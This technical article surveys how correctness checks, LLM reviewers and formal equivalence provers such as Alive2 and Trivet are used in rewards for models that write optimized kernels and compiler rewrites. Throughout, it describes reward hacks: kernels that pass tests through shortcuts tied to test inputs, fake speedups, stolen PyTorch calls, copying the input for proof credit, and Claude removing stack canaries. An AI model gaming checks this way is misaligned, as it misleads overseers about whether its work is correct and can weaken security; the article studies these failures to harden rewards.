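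KernelBench-Verified would probably accept the zeros too. Multiplying the inputs by 3 raises the largest possible output only to e³/N, about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still below the benchmark's looser tolerance of 10⁻³. The test would reject the zeros if it used shorter rows or inputs up to 10, so this flaw is easy to fix once someone has calculated the largest possible output.

Tests can also reject correct code. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a vector, and each output is the sum of about a million products. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a correct textbook kernel that adds the products from left to right, and the harness rejected it because its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. PyTorch adds the products in another order, which can change the result because the computer rounds after every step. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216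 because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves the number unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as they usually do in KernelBench, each sum is around 262,000. The rule then allows a difference of about 26, so 53.5 is over the limit even though it is only 0.02% of the sum. When Martínez and Sorensen switched to Kahan summation, which tracks and corrects for rounding error, the difference fell to about 0.03.

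Five matrix-multiplication kernels in Triton failed for a related reason. By default, Triton sends 32-bit multiplications to the GPU's matrix units, which round the inputs before multiplying. Zhang and colleagues switched on this same mode to make the reference program realistic. All five failed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and passed at 10⁻³.

No single tolerance suits every task. Zhang and colleagues chose 10⁻³ because long sums can legitimately differ by more than 10⁻⁴. Under the stricter 10⁻⁴ tolerance, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. The model's average speedup on solved tasks looked better, rising from 0.90 to 1.25, because the rejected kernels were mostly slow. Formal checking also requires someone to decide how much rounding a proof should permit.

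### Rules and reviewers that read the code

Developers use static rules, which search a program's text for forbidden calls, to catch candidates that call PyTorch instead of implementing the computation themselves. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined such rules with a language model that reviews the code, and used both in the reward for an 8-billion-parameter model that writes Triton kernels.

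The first rule looks for a function marked as a Triton kernel. The second checks that the program calls it, and flags PyTorch operations that do the main computation. A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, then judges whether the kernel performs the required operation. The harness also compiles the program and compares its output with the reference on five random inputs. A candidate that fails any check gets no reward. Woo and colleagues capped the reward for speed at a speedup of 2 to keep training stable. The cap also limits the reward from a false timing, since a fake 374-fold speedup gets no more than a real twofold one.

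The reviewer's instructions forbid copying the input, adding zero, or leaving out necessary steps. One rejected kernel, supposedly a group normalization, loaded each number, squared it, and stored the original number. Another added a small correction in Triton while PyTorch performed the convolution. This second kernel came from KernelBook, a public dataset of example kernels, so a model could learn the shortcut by imitation before any reinforcement learning.

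Woo and colleagues scored existing models with and without the screening, counting a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts was correct. The screening lowered the score of AutoTriton, another 8-billion-parameter model trained to write Triton, from 87% to 57% on single-operation tasks and from 94% to 1% on chained operations. Almost all of the model's apparent successes on chained operations relied on PyTorch for work its own code was supposed to do, or broke another rule.

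This comparison changes only the scoring, and the study has no training run without the checks. The closest substitute is a comparison of AutoTriton and TritonRL, two models trained from the same base, Seed-Coder. Seed-Coder itself produced at least one valid kernel in ten attempts on 49% of the chained tasks. AutoTriton, whose training checked Triton syntax by rule, did so on 11%, and TritonRL did so on 86%. The two training methods also differ in their data and rewards, so the gap can't all be attributed to the screening. The same kind of screening determined which kernels counted as valid in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the reviewer accepts.

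Li and colleagues also used a reviewing model for CUDA-L1 and gave it a database of known hacks for comparison. They added prohibitions to the prompt, such as a ban on caching results. The current version of their paper doesn't report how many hacks the reviewer catches. The database should help most with repeats and close variants of earlier hacks.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on reviewers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 separately review the 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and still beat the faster reference. Both models called 405 legitimate. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly over NaN values and similar edge cases. Claude alone flagged eight, which contained algebra errors whose effect stayed within the tolerance. Both flagged six, and on manual review the researchers judged four to be hacks and two to be legitimate uses of fixed sizes.

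Four hacks in 453 is a low rate, but that excludes the eight kernels with incorrect algebra. A reward function that rejected only what both reviewers flagged would have accepted all eight.

The four confirmed hacks are also less alike than that label suggests. The clearest error is in a kernel by Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model, that ran 8.3 times as fast as the reference. The task was to compute the average of max(0, 1 − p·t) over a large table of predictions p, where each column has its own target t of +1 or −1. The kernel used the row's target instead. Across a billion random entries, the two averages are nearly equal, so the kernel passed every test. The error shows up in a two-by-two table with targets +1 and −1, where every prediction is 0 except for a 1 in the first row and second column. The correct average is 1.25, but the kernel's is 0.75. Zhang and colleagues call this a hack, though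 it looks much like an ordinary indexing mistake.

In another of the four, GPT-5.5's kernel computed running products along each row and stopped once the product reached exactly zero, with the rest of the output already set to zero. The kernel is correct for finite numbers. As the other reviewer, GPT-5.5 correctly noted that only an infinity or a "not a number" value later in the row could change the result. Claude mistakenly objected that the kernel would give wrong results for larger inputs, where the product doesn't reach zero and the loop continues. The 4.3-fold speedup depends on the test data, in which the product rounds to zero within about 150 of 32,768 steps. The kernel could be proved equivalent for finite inputs, but its speedup would disappear on data with larger numbers.

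Of the remaining two, one replaced a computed length with a constant that is correct unless part of the data is all zeros, and the other replaced a random starting state with zeros. The second gained only 2% in speed, and exact equivalence isn't well defined for it because its reference program is itself random.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and exact sizes from the prompts for these four tasks, the models wrote new kernels without the shortcuts. To extend this to the whole benchmark, someone would have to describe each task's input shapes by hand, and the prompts would no longer include the exact sizes that legitimate kernels use to run fast.

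### When testing amounts to a proof

Once someone has described a hack, a simple fix usually stops it. Negative inputs catch the ReLU shortcut, a better timer catches hidden streams, and a text search catches most calls to PyTorch. Tests also run the compiled program on a real GPU, so they can reveal compiler or hardware faults that a proof about the source code would miss. Even Martínez and Sorensen, who call testing "hopelessly inadequate" for this purpose, have their agents pass KernelBench's tests before attempting a proof, because tests can expose errors quickly and with little computation.

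Stronger tests and code screening can miss hacks that nobody has described yet. Martínez and Sorensen point out that a kernel could compute softmax correctly except when a secret value appears in the input, and random tests would almost never hit that value. Such a trigger saves no time, so a speed reward gives a model no reason to plant one. But the reward does favor a kernel that detects the test inputs and takes a shortcut only on those.

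Testing is as good as proof when the harness tries every relevant input. Short sorting routines are a good example. DeepMind's AlphaDev, announced in 2023, used reinforcement learning to find faster assembly code for sorting three, four or five numbers. If such a routine only compares its inputs with one another and copies them, it takes the same steps for 2, 9, 5 as for 10, 70, 30, because both have the smallest number first and the largest second. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, and five numbers in 541. If the routine correctly sorts one example of each ordering, it sorts every input correctly.

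ReLU seems to allow the same treatment. It handles each number separately, and a 32-bit format has only about 4.3 billion bit patterns, so three matrices of the benchmark's size could hold them all. If a candidate also handles each number separately, passing on those three matrices proves it correct for matrices of that size. But a candidate that uses the first number to determine how it processes the rest could pass and still be wrong on a fourth matrix. More test runs can't rule that out, so someone has to examine how the code works.

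## How translation validation proves an optimized program correct

Compiler engineers have long worried about rewrites that pass the tests but change the results. One solution is to prove the compiler correct for every program it might receive, but that is an enormous task, and any change to the compiler, however minor, means redoing the proof. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking each run of the compiler instead. After each run, a separate tool compares the input program with the output program and tries to prove that the output correctly implements the input.

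The tool ignores how the compiler produced its output. If it finds a proof, it writes out the steps, and a much simpler program checks them. If it fails, it produces a counterexample. Pnueli and colleagues wanted the proof checker to be small enough to verify more or less by reading it, so nobody would have to trust the complicated proof search.

*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) showed that the technique could work on a real compiler, gcc, without help from the compiler itself. Necula's tool compared the program before and after each optimization pass while gcc compiled large programs, including itself and the Linux kernel. Validation made compilation take four times as long. The tool rarely raised false alarms for most optimizations, but for some it raised them on about 10% of functions.

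Translation validation suits a language model even better than a compiler. Nobody knows how to prove that a network with billions of parameters writes only correct programs, and during reinforcement learning such a proof would no longer apply after the next update. A validator needs only the reference program and the candidate.

Mukherjee and Regehr, in *Iago*, used a language model in this way to find short rewrites for the LLVM compiler. An older tool, Souper, tries large numbers of instruction sequences and needs about 24 hours on 128 processor cores to work through the SQLite database. Iago instead asks a model for a few plausible candidates and checks each with Alive2. When a candidate failed, sending the counterexample back to the model didn't help, and simply telling it to try again worked somewhat better. Keeping the structure of the wrong answer and having a solver work out the constants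 worked best. Iago found 7.4% fewer rewrites than Souper, but 35.7% of them were new.

### How Alive2 compares two functions

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a validator for LLVM's intermediate representation, the language into which LLVM translates C, C++, Rust and others before optimizing them. The validator takes two functions and turns each into a set of formulas. It goes through the instructions and writes each intermediate result as an expression in the function's inputs. Where the code branches, the expression becomes conditional, with one value if the test holds and another if it doesn't. The resulting formulas describe the function's return value, the contents of memory, and the inputs on which the function's behaviour is undefined.

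Alive2 then passes the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula about numbers, bits or arrays true. The formulas describe an input on which the candidate does something the reference program does not allow. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the candidate is correct within the limits of Alive2's model, and Alive2 prints "Transformation seems to be correct!" If the solver finds one, Alive2 prints it as a counterexample, along with the intermediate values that both functions compute from it. If the solver runs out of time or memory, the result is inconclusive.

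What the reference program allows depends on LLVM's two forms of undefined behaviour. *Immediate* undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, places no restriction at all on what the program does. The *deferred* form covers milder cases, such as an overflow in an addition that the code has declared free of overflow. The result is then a special value called poison. Arithmetic on poison gives more poison, which does no harm unless the program uses it for something like deciding a branch, and that is immediate undefined behaviour. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement by three cases, which have to hold for every input:

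| What the reference program does | What the candidate may do |
|---|---|
| Triggers immediate undefined behaviour | Anything |
| Returns poison | Return any value, or poison, without triggering immediate undefined behaviour |
| Returns an ordinary value | Return that same value, without triggering immediate undefined behaviour |

Alive2 checks these conditions, and a similar one for memory, as separate queries because smaller queries are easier for the solver and produce clearer error messages. Before running them, it checks that the functions' stated assumptions can be satisfied. If the assumptions contradict each other, no input satisfies them, so any candidate would trivially pass.

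### Doubling and halving an 8-bit number

A reference program might compute (x × 2) / 2 for a signed 8-bit integer x, while a candidate just returns x. The two are equal in school algebra but not on a machine, because a signed 8-bit integer can only hold values from -128 to 127 and ordinary machine arithmetic wraps around outside that range. For x = 64, the product 128 wraps to -128, and half of that is -64. The candidate returns 64, so it is not a correct rewrite of the reference.

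A solver can find this without trying inputs one by one. Write x as its eight bits, from the top bit b₇, which gives the sign, down to b₀. Doubling shifts every bit one place to the left and loses b₇. Halving shifts the bits back and fills the gap with a copy of the new top bit:

$$b_7 b_6 b_5 \ldots b_0 \;\xrightarrow{\times 2}\; b_6 b_5 \ldots b_0\, 0 \;\xrightarrow{/2}\; b_6 b_6 b_5 \ldots b_0$$

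The result differs from x only in the top bit, where b₆ has replaced b₇. So the question of whether any input breaks the rewrite comes down to whether this formula can be true:

$$b_7 \neq b_6$$

It can, for example when the number is 64, which is 01000000 in binary, with b₇ = 0 and b₆ = 1. The rewrite fails on half of all inputs, those above 63 or below -64. It also fails on half of all 32-bit inputs, but the smallest positive one is 1,073,741,824, which a test suite with everyday values would never include.

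Now suppose the reference program declares that its multiplication never overflows. LLVM has a flag for this called `nsw`, for "no signed wrap", and compilers attach it to signed arithmetic in C, where overflow is undefined. An overflowing product is then poison, and so is its half. The product overflows exactly when b₇ and b₆ differ, so on those inputs the candidate may return anything. A failure now requires an input on which the product does *not* overflow and the results still differ:

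$$(b_7 = b_6) \;\wedge\; (b_7 \neq b_6)$$

No choice of bits satisfies both halves of the formula, so the solver reports that it can't be true, which proves the rewrite correct for all 256 inputs. The two versions of the reference program use the same instructions and would compile to the same machine code on most processors, but a single flag determines whether the rewrite is a bug or a legitimate optimization.

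### What undefined behaviour permits

Because refinement works in only one direction, an optimizer may drop the `nsw` flag, which gives the new code a definite result where the old code had poison, but it may not add the flag. Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1* gives another example, in which the reference program divides x by y and the candidate does the same unless y is 0, in which case it returns 8888. Alive2 accepts the candidate because division by zero is undefined, so any result is allowed there. If the two programs are swapped, Alive2 rejects the rewrite because the new program is undefined when y is 0, where the old one returned 8888.

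Compiler engineers can easily miss cases where an optimization introduces overflow. Lopes and colleagues caught one such bug in LLVM, where an optimization regrouped a sum of four signed 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d, as (a + c) + (b + d) so that the processor could do two additions at once. All the additions carried the `nsw` ("no signed wrap") flag, which makes the result poison, an invalid value, if signed overflow occurs. With the inputs 100, -100, 100 and -100, the original additions give 0, 100 and 0, so none of them overflows. The regrouped version computes 100 + 100, which overflows and produces poison. Dropping the flag from the new code fixed the bug, because the two partial sums then wrap to -56 and 56, which still add up to 0.

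These rules work well for compilers, but when used in a reward they let a candidate skip work wherever the reference program's behavior is undefined, whether or not the programmer meant to allow it. For example, a C function might guard against overflow with the test `if (x + 100 < x)` and return an error code when the test succeeds. If x is signed, the test can succeed only after an overflow, which C leaves undefined, so a candidate that deletes the guard is a valid refinement and slightly faster. The programmer wrote the guard for exactly this case and would call its removal a bug.

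If the reference program has undefined behaviour on every input, every program refines it, including a candidate that returns 0 immediately. For example, the reference might always read one element past the end of an array and then ignore the value. Such a program passes its tests and may never cause trouble in practice. But a sound checker would have to accept the candidate that returns 0, and a reward for speed would score it highly.

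Checking refinement in both directions, which Alive2 offers as an option, would reject the candidate that returns 0. But it would also reject replacing (x × 2) / 2 with x under `nsw`, and it would still accept a candidate that is undefined on the same inputs as the reference. Repairing the reference program is safer. Its author can specify that arithmetic wraps, correct the stray read, and define a result for each input that matters. For inputs that don't matter, LLVM has an `assume` instruction, which makes any violation of a stated condition undefined. This lets the author choose the inputs on which the optimizer may change the program's behavior.

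Mukherjee and Regehr ran into a related problem, which they call the monkey's paw, after the story in which wishes come true in unwelcome ways. They had asked for correct syntax and a valid refinement. One answer replaced the test `(x & ~y) == 0` with `x == y`, on the condition that x equals y. Both tests are always true under that condition, so the rewrite is valid but of little use.

### The bugs Alive2 has found

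LLVM's test suite includes about 36,000 functions that exercise its optimizations, and these tests normally all pass. Lopes and colleagues ran the same functions through Alive2, ignored the expected outputs, and checked only whether each optimized function refined the original. Alive2 flagged 121 violations, of which 15 came from errors in Alive2 itself or from tests that are supposed to fail. Many of the rest were already known. The team reported 47 new bugs, and LLVM's developers had fixed 28 of them by publication.

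Lopes and Regehr explain that a passing test suite can contain so many bugs because the tests mostly check the form of the output. For example, a test for turning division by a power of two into a shift might only check that the result contains a shift instruction. The largest group of violations, 43, involved values that LLVM leaves unspecified, which people who write optimizations tend to forget. Few of the violations were plain arithmetic mistakes.

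LLVM's developers have since started using Alive2. By 2025, more than 900 reports in the project's issue tracker linked to Alive2's website, and over 1,300 changes to LLVM's code mentioned the tool, according to a talk by Berger and colleagues.

The talk presented an extension to assembly code, which is what the model trained by Wei and colleagues rewrites. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, called arm-tv. It translates 64-bit ARM assembly back into LLVM's intermediate representation and uses Alive2 to compare the result with the code LLVM compiled into that assembly. It has found 46 previously unknown bugs.

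One of these bugs concerned a function that replaces one byte in a 16-byte block, at a position the caller supplies. For positions above 15, LLVM's rules make the new contents of the block poison. The assembly code added the position to the block's address and wrote the byte there, so a position of 1,000 would overwrite unrelated memory. When the contents are poison, the candidate can put any value in the block, but it can't write outside it. The corrected code uses only the last four bits of the position. When the position is too large, it still writes a useless byte, but does so inside the block, which is a valid refinement. Ordinary testing would have had trouble catching this bug, because someone would have had to notice the corrupted memory and trace it back to its cause.

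### Where Alive2 gives up and what it misses

The functions in a compiler's test suite are small. To see how Alive2 copes with ordinary software, Lopes and colleagues compiled five applications, among them gzip and SQLite, and checked functions before and after optimization. Each call to the solver could take up to one minute and one gigabyte of memory. Adding up the five applications gives these results:

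| Result | Function pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 5,364 | 22% |
| Found incorrect | 84 | 0.3% |
| Out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
| Used a feature Alive2 didn't support | 12,840 | 53% |

In these figures from 2021, Alive2 reached a verdict on fewer than a quarter of the pairs. The largest group of unresolved pairs was partly due to unfinished engineering, since the most common obstacles were function pointers and missing descriptions of library functions. Timeouts are harder to fix. Raising the limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

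The solver can fail to prove very simple facts. For whole numbers x and y, with division rounding down, (x / y) × y is never greater than x. Liao and colleagues gave Alive2 this fact for 32-bit numbers, and it had not returned an answer after two hours. The solver breaks arithmetic into operations on single bits, as in the doubling example, and multiplying or dividing two unknown 32-bit numbers produces a huge number of interconnected operations. The one-line reason that the fact is true is hard to recover from those operations.

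Alive2 examines one function at a time, so it can't check an optimization that moves code between functions. When a function calls another whose code isn't available to Alive2, the tool assumes that the call may return any value and may change memory. If a counterexample depends on Alive2's assumptions about an unsupported feature, Alive2 reports the feature instead of the counterexample, because its designers mainly wanted to avoid false alarms.

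At worst, these compromises leave the checker without an answer, but others let wrong code through. Lopes and colleagues picked 36 publicly known LLVM bugs at random, and Alive2 caught 29. Five of the seven misses happened because Alive2 assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even if it has received their addresses. Another miss involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 doesn't support, and the last involved a loop that has to run about 65,000 times before the error appears.

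Alive2 unrolls a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times, and it checks only inputs on which the loop finishes within that many iterations. If the reference program adds up n numbers and Alive2 unrolls the loop eight times, a candidate that returns the correct sum when n is at most 8 and returns 0 otherwise would pass. This candidate exploits the bound in the same way that the ReLU shortcut exploits the test inputs. Some legitimate optimizations also need a high bound. If the new code processes 32 elements at a time, the original loop has to run 64 times to cover two iterations of the new one. Raising the bound makes every formula bigger, and when Lopes and colleagues raised it on LLVM's test suite, the number of proofs fell because more checks ran out of time or memory.

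### Proving a loop for any number of rounds

Mathematicians prove statements about all whole numbers by induction, which also works for loops. One shows that some fact, called a *loop invariant*, holds before the first iteration, and that if it holds before any iteration, it also holds before the next. To compare two programs, the invariant has to connect the variables of one with those of the other.

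Necula's main example, slightly simplified, fills an array a with the values 3, g + 3, 2g + 3 and so on:

```
for i = 0 to n-1:
    a[i] = g*i + 3
```

Multiplication used to be slow, so compilers liked to replace it with a running total:

```
v = 3
for i = 0 to n-1:
    a[i] = v
    v = v + g
```

The invariant says that at the start of each round both programs have the same i, the same n, the same g and the same memory, and that

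$$v = g \cdot i + 3$$

Before the first round, i is 0 and v is 3, so the equation v = g·i + 3 holds. If it holds at the start of some round, both programs write the same number to a[i]. The candidate then adds g to v, and both programs add 1 to i. The new v is (g·i + 3) + g, which equals g·(i + 1) + 3, so the equation holds again. Both loops stop when i reaches n, so the programs write the same values to a for every n. The proof doesn't require running either program.

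A *simulation relation* extends this to whole programs. It is a list of matching places in the two programs, each with the equations that connect their variables there. For each entry, the checker assumes the equations, follows both programs to the next matching places, and checks that the equations listed there hold. The code between one entry and the next has no loops, so each check is finite.

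The candidate matches the original program only if g keeps its value throughout the loop, and the proof above assumes that it does. If n is larger than the array, the write to a[i] could overwrite g, and the two programs would then behave differently. Because writing past the end of an array is undefined in C, Necula's tool and gcc both assume that this doesn't happen.

Finding the relation is harder than checking it, which is mostly routine. Necula's tool guessed the relation from clues in gcc's output, such as the serial numbers that instructions keep from one pass to the next and the line numbers meant for debugging. A language model that rewrites a function from scratch leaves no such clues, and it may change far more at once than a compiler pass does. But the model could supply the relation along with the candidate. Nobody would need to trust that relation, because a wrong one would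 fail the check.

### Trivet: proofs written by a language model

In September 2026 Liao and colleagues presented Trivet, which has a language model write a proof when a solver can't find one. The model writes these proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step.

Trivet first uses ordinary software, without a language model, to translate both functions into Lean, state the theorem that the candidate refines the reference, and split the proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour can arise. This software also proves the routine cases, such as those where the reference is undefined and there is little or nothing to prove. The remaining cases typically require a proof that the two functions return the same value and that the candidate adds no undefined behaviour. GPT-5.5 attempts these proofs and revises them in response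 to Lean's error messages.

Trivet accepts a finished proof only if it passes Lean's kernel check, contains no placeholders, and uses only Lean's standard axioms. The theorem and both functions must also be unchanged. Otherwise, the model could finish its task by proving something easier.

At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample. It proposes concrete inputs, and Lean evaluates both functions on them to check whether the results differ. The search ends after five failed proposals. Whichever attempt succeeds first decides the verdict. A mistake by the model can waste time but can't lead to a wrong verdict, provided that Lean and the translation into it are correct.

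Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 rewrites based on real ones from LLVM, half of them valid and half invalid. Half of the 148 rewrites were for numbers of a fixed width, such as 32 bits. The other half left the width open, so a single proof has to cover every permitted width, which Alive2 can't do.

| Rewrites | Number | Solved by Trivet | Solved by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop, fixed size, valid | 30 | 30 | 20 |
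| No loop, fixed size, invalid | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| No loop, any size, valid | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| No loop, any size, invalid | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Loop, valid | 14 | 14 | Not compared |
| Loop, invalid | 14 | 13 | Not compared |

The comparison with Alive2 overstates Trivet's advantage, because the researchers chose half of the fixed-size cases for being too hard for Alive2 to settle in ten seconds. Alive2 took less than a second on each of the 15 easy valid cases, while Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes. Of the 15 hard valid cases, Alive2 proved five within two hours, and Trivet proved all 15 in about 3 to 21 minutes each. A proof for a rewrite without loops cost about $1.50 on average. When GPT-5.5 had to write the whole proof without the preparatory work, it proved only 47 of the 60 valid cases without loops, at roughly nine times the cost.

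The results on loops are the most interesting, since they hold for any number of rounds. In one case the reference program divides n by a, then repeatedly subtracts b from the result and counts the subtractions. The candidate computes n / (a × b) in a single division. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the reference gets 33, subtracts 4 eight times and returns 8, and 100 / 12 rounded down is also 8. GPT-5.5 had to come up with an invariant, and it found

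$$q + \lfloor x/b \rfloor = \lfloor n/(a \cdot b) \rfloor$$

where q counts the subtractions so far and x is what remains. After three subtractions in the example, q is 3, x is 21, and 3 + 5 is again 8. Each subtraction raises q by one and lowers ⌊x/b⌋ by one, so the sum never changes.

However, all 28 loops had the same simple shape, and the candidate always replaced the loop with loop-free code. Most speed-ups in numerical code reorganize a loop instead of removing it, and Trivet still cannot handle those. It also cannot handle memory operations or floating-point arithmetic, which make up most of a GPU kernel.

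The one rewrite that Trivet couldn't settle replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. The two give the same result for ordinary numbers, but they differ when x is poison and n is 0. The loop then never runs and returns 0, while the multiplication still uses x and returns poison. GPT-5.5 used up its five proposals without finding this case, and no test with actual numbers would find it either. Whether the difference matters depends on what the surrounding program does with the result. Adding LLVM's `freeze` instruction fixes the rewrite by turning poison into an arbitrary but fixed number, which gives 0 when multiplied by 0.

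## Using a formal checker inside the reward

An equivalence checker can screen a finished model's programs one at a time, but a training run produces thousands of candidates and needs a score for each. People who searched for faster code without language models ran into this problem first, and they handled it by running quick tests before attempting a slow proof.

### Tests first, then a proof

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, describe STOKE, a tool that looks for faster versions of short pieces of x86 assembly code without loops. STOKE makes a random change to the current program, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one, and computes a cost:

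$$\text{cost} = \text{eq} + \text{perf}$$

The term eq measures how much the candidate's results differ from the reference program's, and perf estimates the candidate's running time. STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the cost. It sometimes also keeps a change that raises the cost, so that the search can escape from programs that no single change improves.

Ideally, eq would be 0 if a validator proves the two programs equivalent and 1 otherwise. STOKE's validator, which uses a solver much as Alive2 does, managed fewer than 100 checks per second, too few for a random search. An emulator could run nearly 500,000 tests per second. Schkufza and colleagues therefore combined them:

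$$\text{eq} = \begin{cases} \text{the validator's verdict (0 or 1)} & \text{if the candidate passes every test} \\ \text{the number of wrong output bits, plus penalties for crashes} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the validator rejects a candidate that passed the tests, it returns a counterexample, and STOKE adds that input to the tests. Any later candidate with the same fault fails that test and never reaches the validator. STOKE begins with 32 tests per program and needed few failed validations to build a set that predicted the validator's result well. For the ReLU shortcut, the first failed proof would add a matrix containing a negative number, and every later copy of the shortcut would fail that test.

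In its best-known result, STOKE rewrote a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library. At its highest optimization setting, the gcc compiler had built one large multiplication out of four 64-bit ones. STOKE found a version that does it with a single instruction. This version runs 1.6 times as fast as gcc's and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten assembly. The validator proved STOKE's version equivalent to the unoptimized code.

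Counting wrong bits gives partial credit to programs that are almost correct, but it can also give credit to useless ones. Suppose the reference program rounds a number up to the next power of two, so that 5 becomes 8. In binary, every power of two has exactly one 1, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. It scores as nearly correct even though it contains no part of the computation. In STOKE this only wastes search time, because the validator keeps the zero program out of the final result. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) kept the same kind of cost function and used machine learning to choose which changes to try.

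### Training on tests alone

STOKE worked on at most 50 instructions at a time. In *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a model on assembly programs that average 130 lines and contain loops, which they say existing assembly checkers can't handle. They used tests in training instead, about nine per program. The first version of the paper reported that 96.0% of the trained model's programs passed their tests and that the average speedup over gcc's best code was 1.47. The current version reports slightly lower figures, and neither version proves any of the programs equivalent.

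Giving up the proof allowed rewrites that STOKE could not attempt. For example, Claude Opus 4, the strongest existing model in the comparison, replaced a loop that counts the 1s in a 64-bit number with `popcnt`, a single processor instruction that does the same thing.

About a quarter of Claude's passing rewrites removed the *stack canary*, a value that compiler-generated code places next to a function's local data and checks before the function returns. If an overlong input has overwritten the value, the program stops, which blocks a common kind of attack. Removing the check saves a few instructions and changes nothing on ordinary inputs, so the tests pass and a reward for speed would reinforce the removal. An equivalence proof against the original assembly should catch the removal wherever an input can trigger the check. A proof against the C source might not, because C doesn't define what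 happens when a program writes past the end of an array.

### A reward built on Alive2

Checking is easier in LLVM's intermediate code, where Alive2 is available. LLM-Vectorizer, a 2025 system by Jubi Taneja and colleagues, uses a language model to rewrite loops so that they process several elements at once, and discards any rewrite that Alive2 does not accept. According to Ye and colleagues, Alive2 accepted 38.2% of LLM-Vectorizer's test programs. Some of the rest may have been correct, but the system discards them all.

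Fang, Kang and colleagues, in *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026), trained Qwen-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to write code that Alive2 can prove correct. The model had to do the job of `instcombine`, an LLVM pass that applies thousands of small local simplifications. It receives a whole function as the compiler first produces it, with optimization turned off, and writes a faster version.

The functions came from the test suites of LLVM and gcc. Fang and colleagues ran `instcombine` on each one and used Alive2 to compare the result with the input. They kept a pair only if Alive2 proved it correct and the code was short enough for the model to handle. This left 34,190 pairs for training. They built a separate test set of 4,386 functions in the same way.

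The first reward is

$$r = t\,\bigl(1 + a\,(1 + m)\bigr) + b$$

Here t is 1 if the answer has the requested format and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if Alive2 proves the rewrite correct. The bonus m is 1 if the answer is identical to the output of `instcombine`. The last term, b, is a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the text resembles that output, measured by BLEU, a similarity score from machine translation. Plausible values of b give rewards like these:

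| Answer | t | a | m | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right format, wrong program, nearly identical to LLVM's text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Copy of the input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Correct rewrite that differs from LLVM's | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| LLVM's own answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

A wrong answer always scores below 2, the minimum for a verified answer in the right format. It would need b = 1 to reach 2, but b is 1 only when the text matches LLVM's, which Alive2 has already proved correct.

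The second row is the weak point. Every function is equivalent to itself, so a copy of the input earns the credit for a proof without optimizing anything. A weak model would therefore earn more by copying than by trying to optimize. With the values in the table, a model that tries to reproduce LLVM's answer and scores 1.95 when it fails has to succeed more than 27% of the time to earn a higher average reward than it would by copying. If its successes are correct but not identical to LLVM's, it has to succeed about 65% of the time.

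### From error messages to speed

Training Qwen-3B directly on this reward produced a poor optimizer, which Fang and colleagues call Model Zero. Most of its attempts failed Alive2's check, so there was little success to reinforce. The failures were still useful, and the researchers saved each one with Alive2's error message and the correct answer from `instcombine`.

They then went back to Qwen-3B and trained it on these records by imitation, so that it learned to write an attempt, predict Alive2's verdict, and give a corrected answer if the attempt was wrong. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning, using the reward r for the final answer and up to one more point for the prediction. The model gets the full point if it and Alive2 both accept the first attempt. If both reject it, the model gets between 0.5 and 1, depending on how closely its error message resembles Alive2's. If they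 disagree, the model gets no points for the prediction.

This extra point leaves a small loophole, because a deliberate mistake with a predictable error message, followed by the right answer, scores as much as a correct first attempt. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this in theory, but found that predicting the messages was hard enough for the model to drift toward correct first attempts. This stage produces Model-Correctness.

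The last stage rewards speed and drops both the error messages and the comparison with LLVM's answer. For a speedup u over the unoptimized code, the reward is

$$r_{\text{lat}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is no proof, or } u \le 1 \\ \left(\min\left(1, \dfrac{u-1}{U_{\max}-1}\right)\right)^{\gamma} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

U_max is a speedup that `instcombine` exceeds on only a fifth of the training functions. The exponent γ is greater than 1, so large speedups earn disproportionately more. For example, if U_max is 3 and γ is 2, a proved rewrite that doubles the speed earns (1/2)² = 0.25, and one that at least triples it earns 1. A copy has u = 1 and now earns nothing.

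| Model | Proved correct | Copies of the input | Wrong | Invalid code | Inconclusive | Average change in estimated running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B before training | 73.2% | 56.8% | 4.2% | 21.1% | 1.5% | -0.2% |
| Model-Correctness | 89.5% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 3.7% | 1.6% | -38.2% |
| Final model | 89.9% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 1.5% | -50.7% |

All percentages except those in the last column are shares of the 4,386 test functions. The proved programs include copies of the input, so the proved share alone is a poor measure of optimization. The untrained model's proved share was 73.2%, but only 16.4% without the copies. `instcombine` could simplify every test function, so every copy was a missed optimization. Model Zero's proved share was only 50.1%, but it produced faster code than the untrained model because it tried to change the programs.

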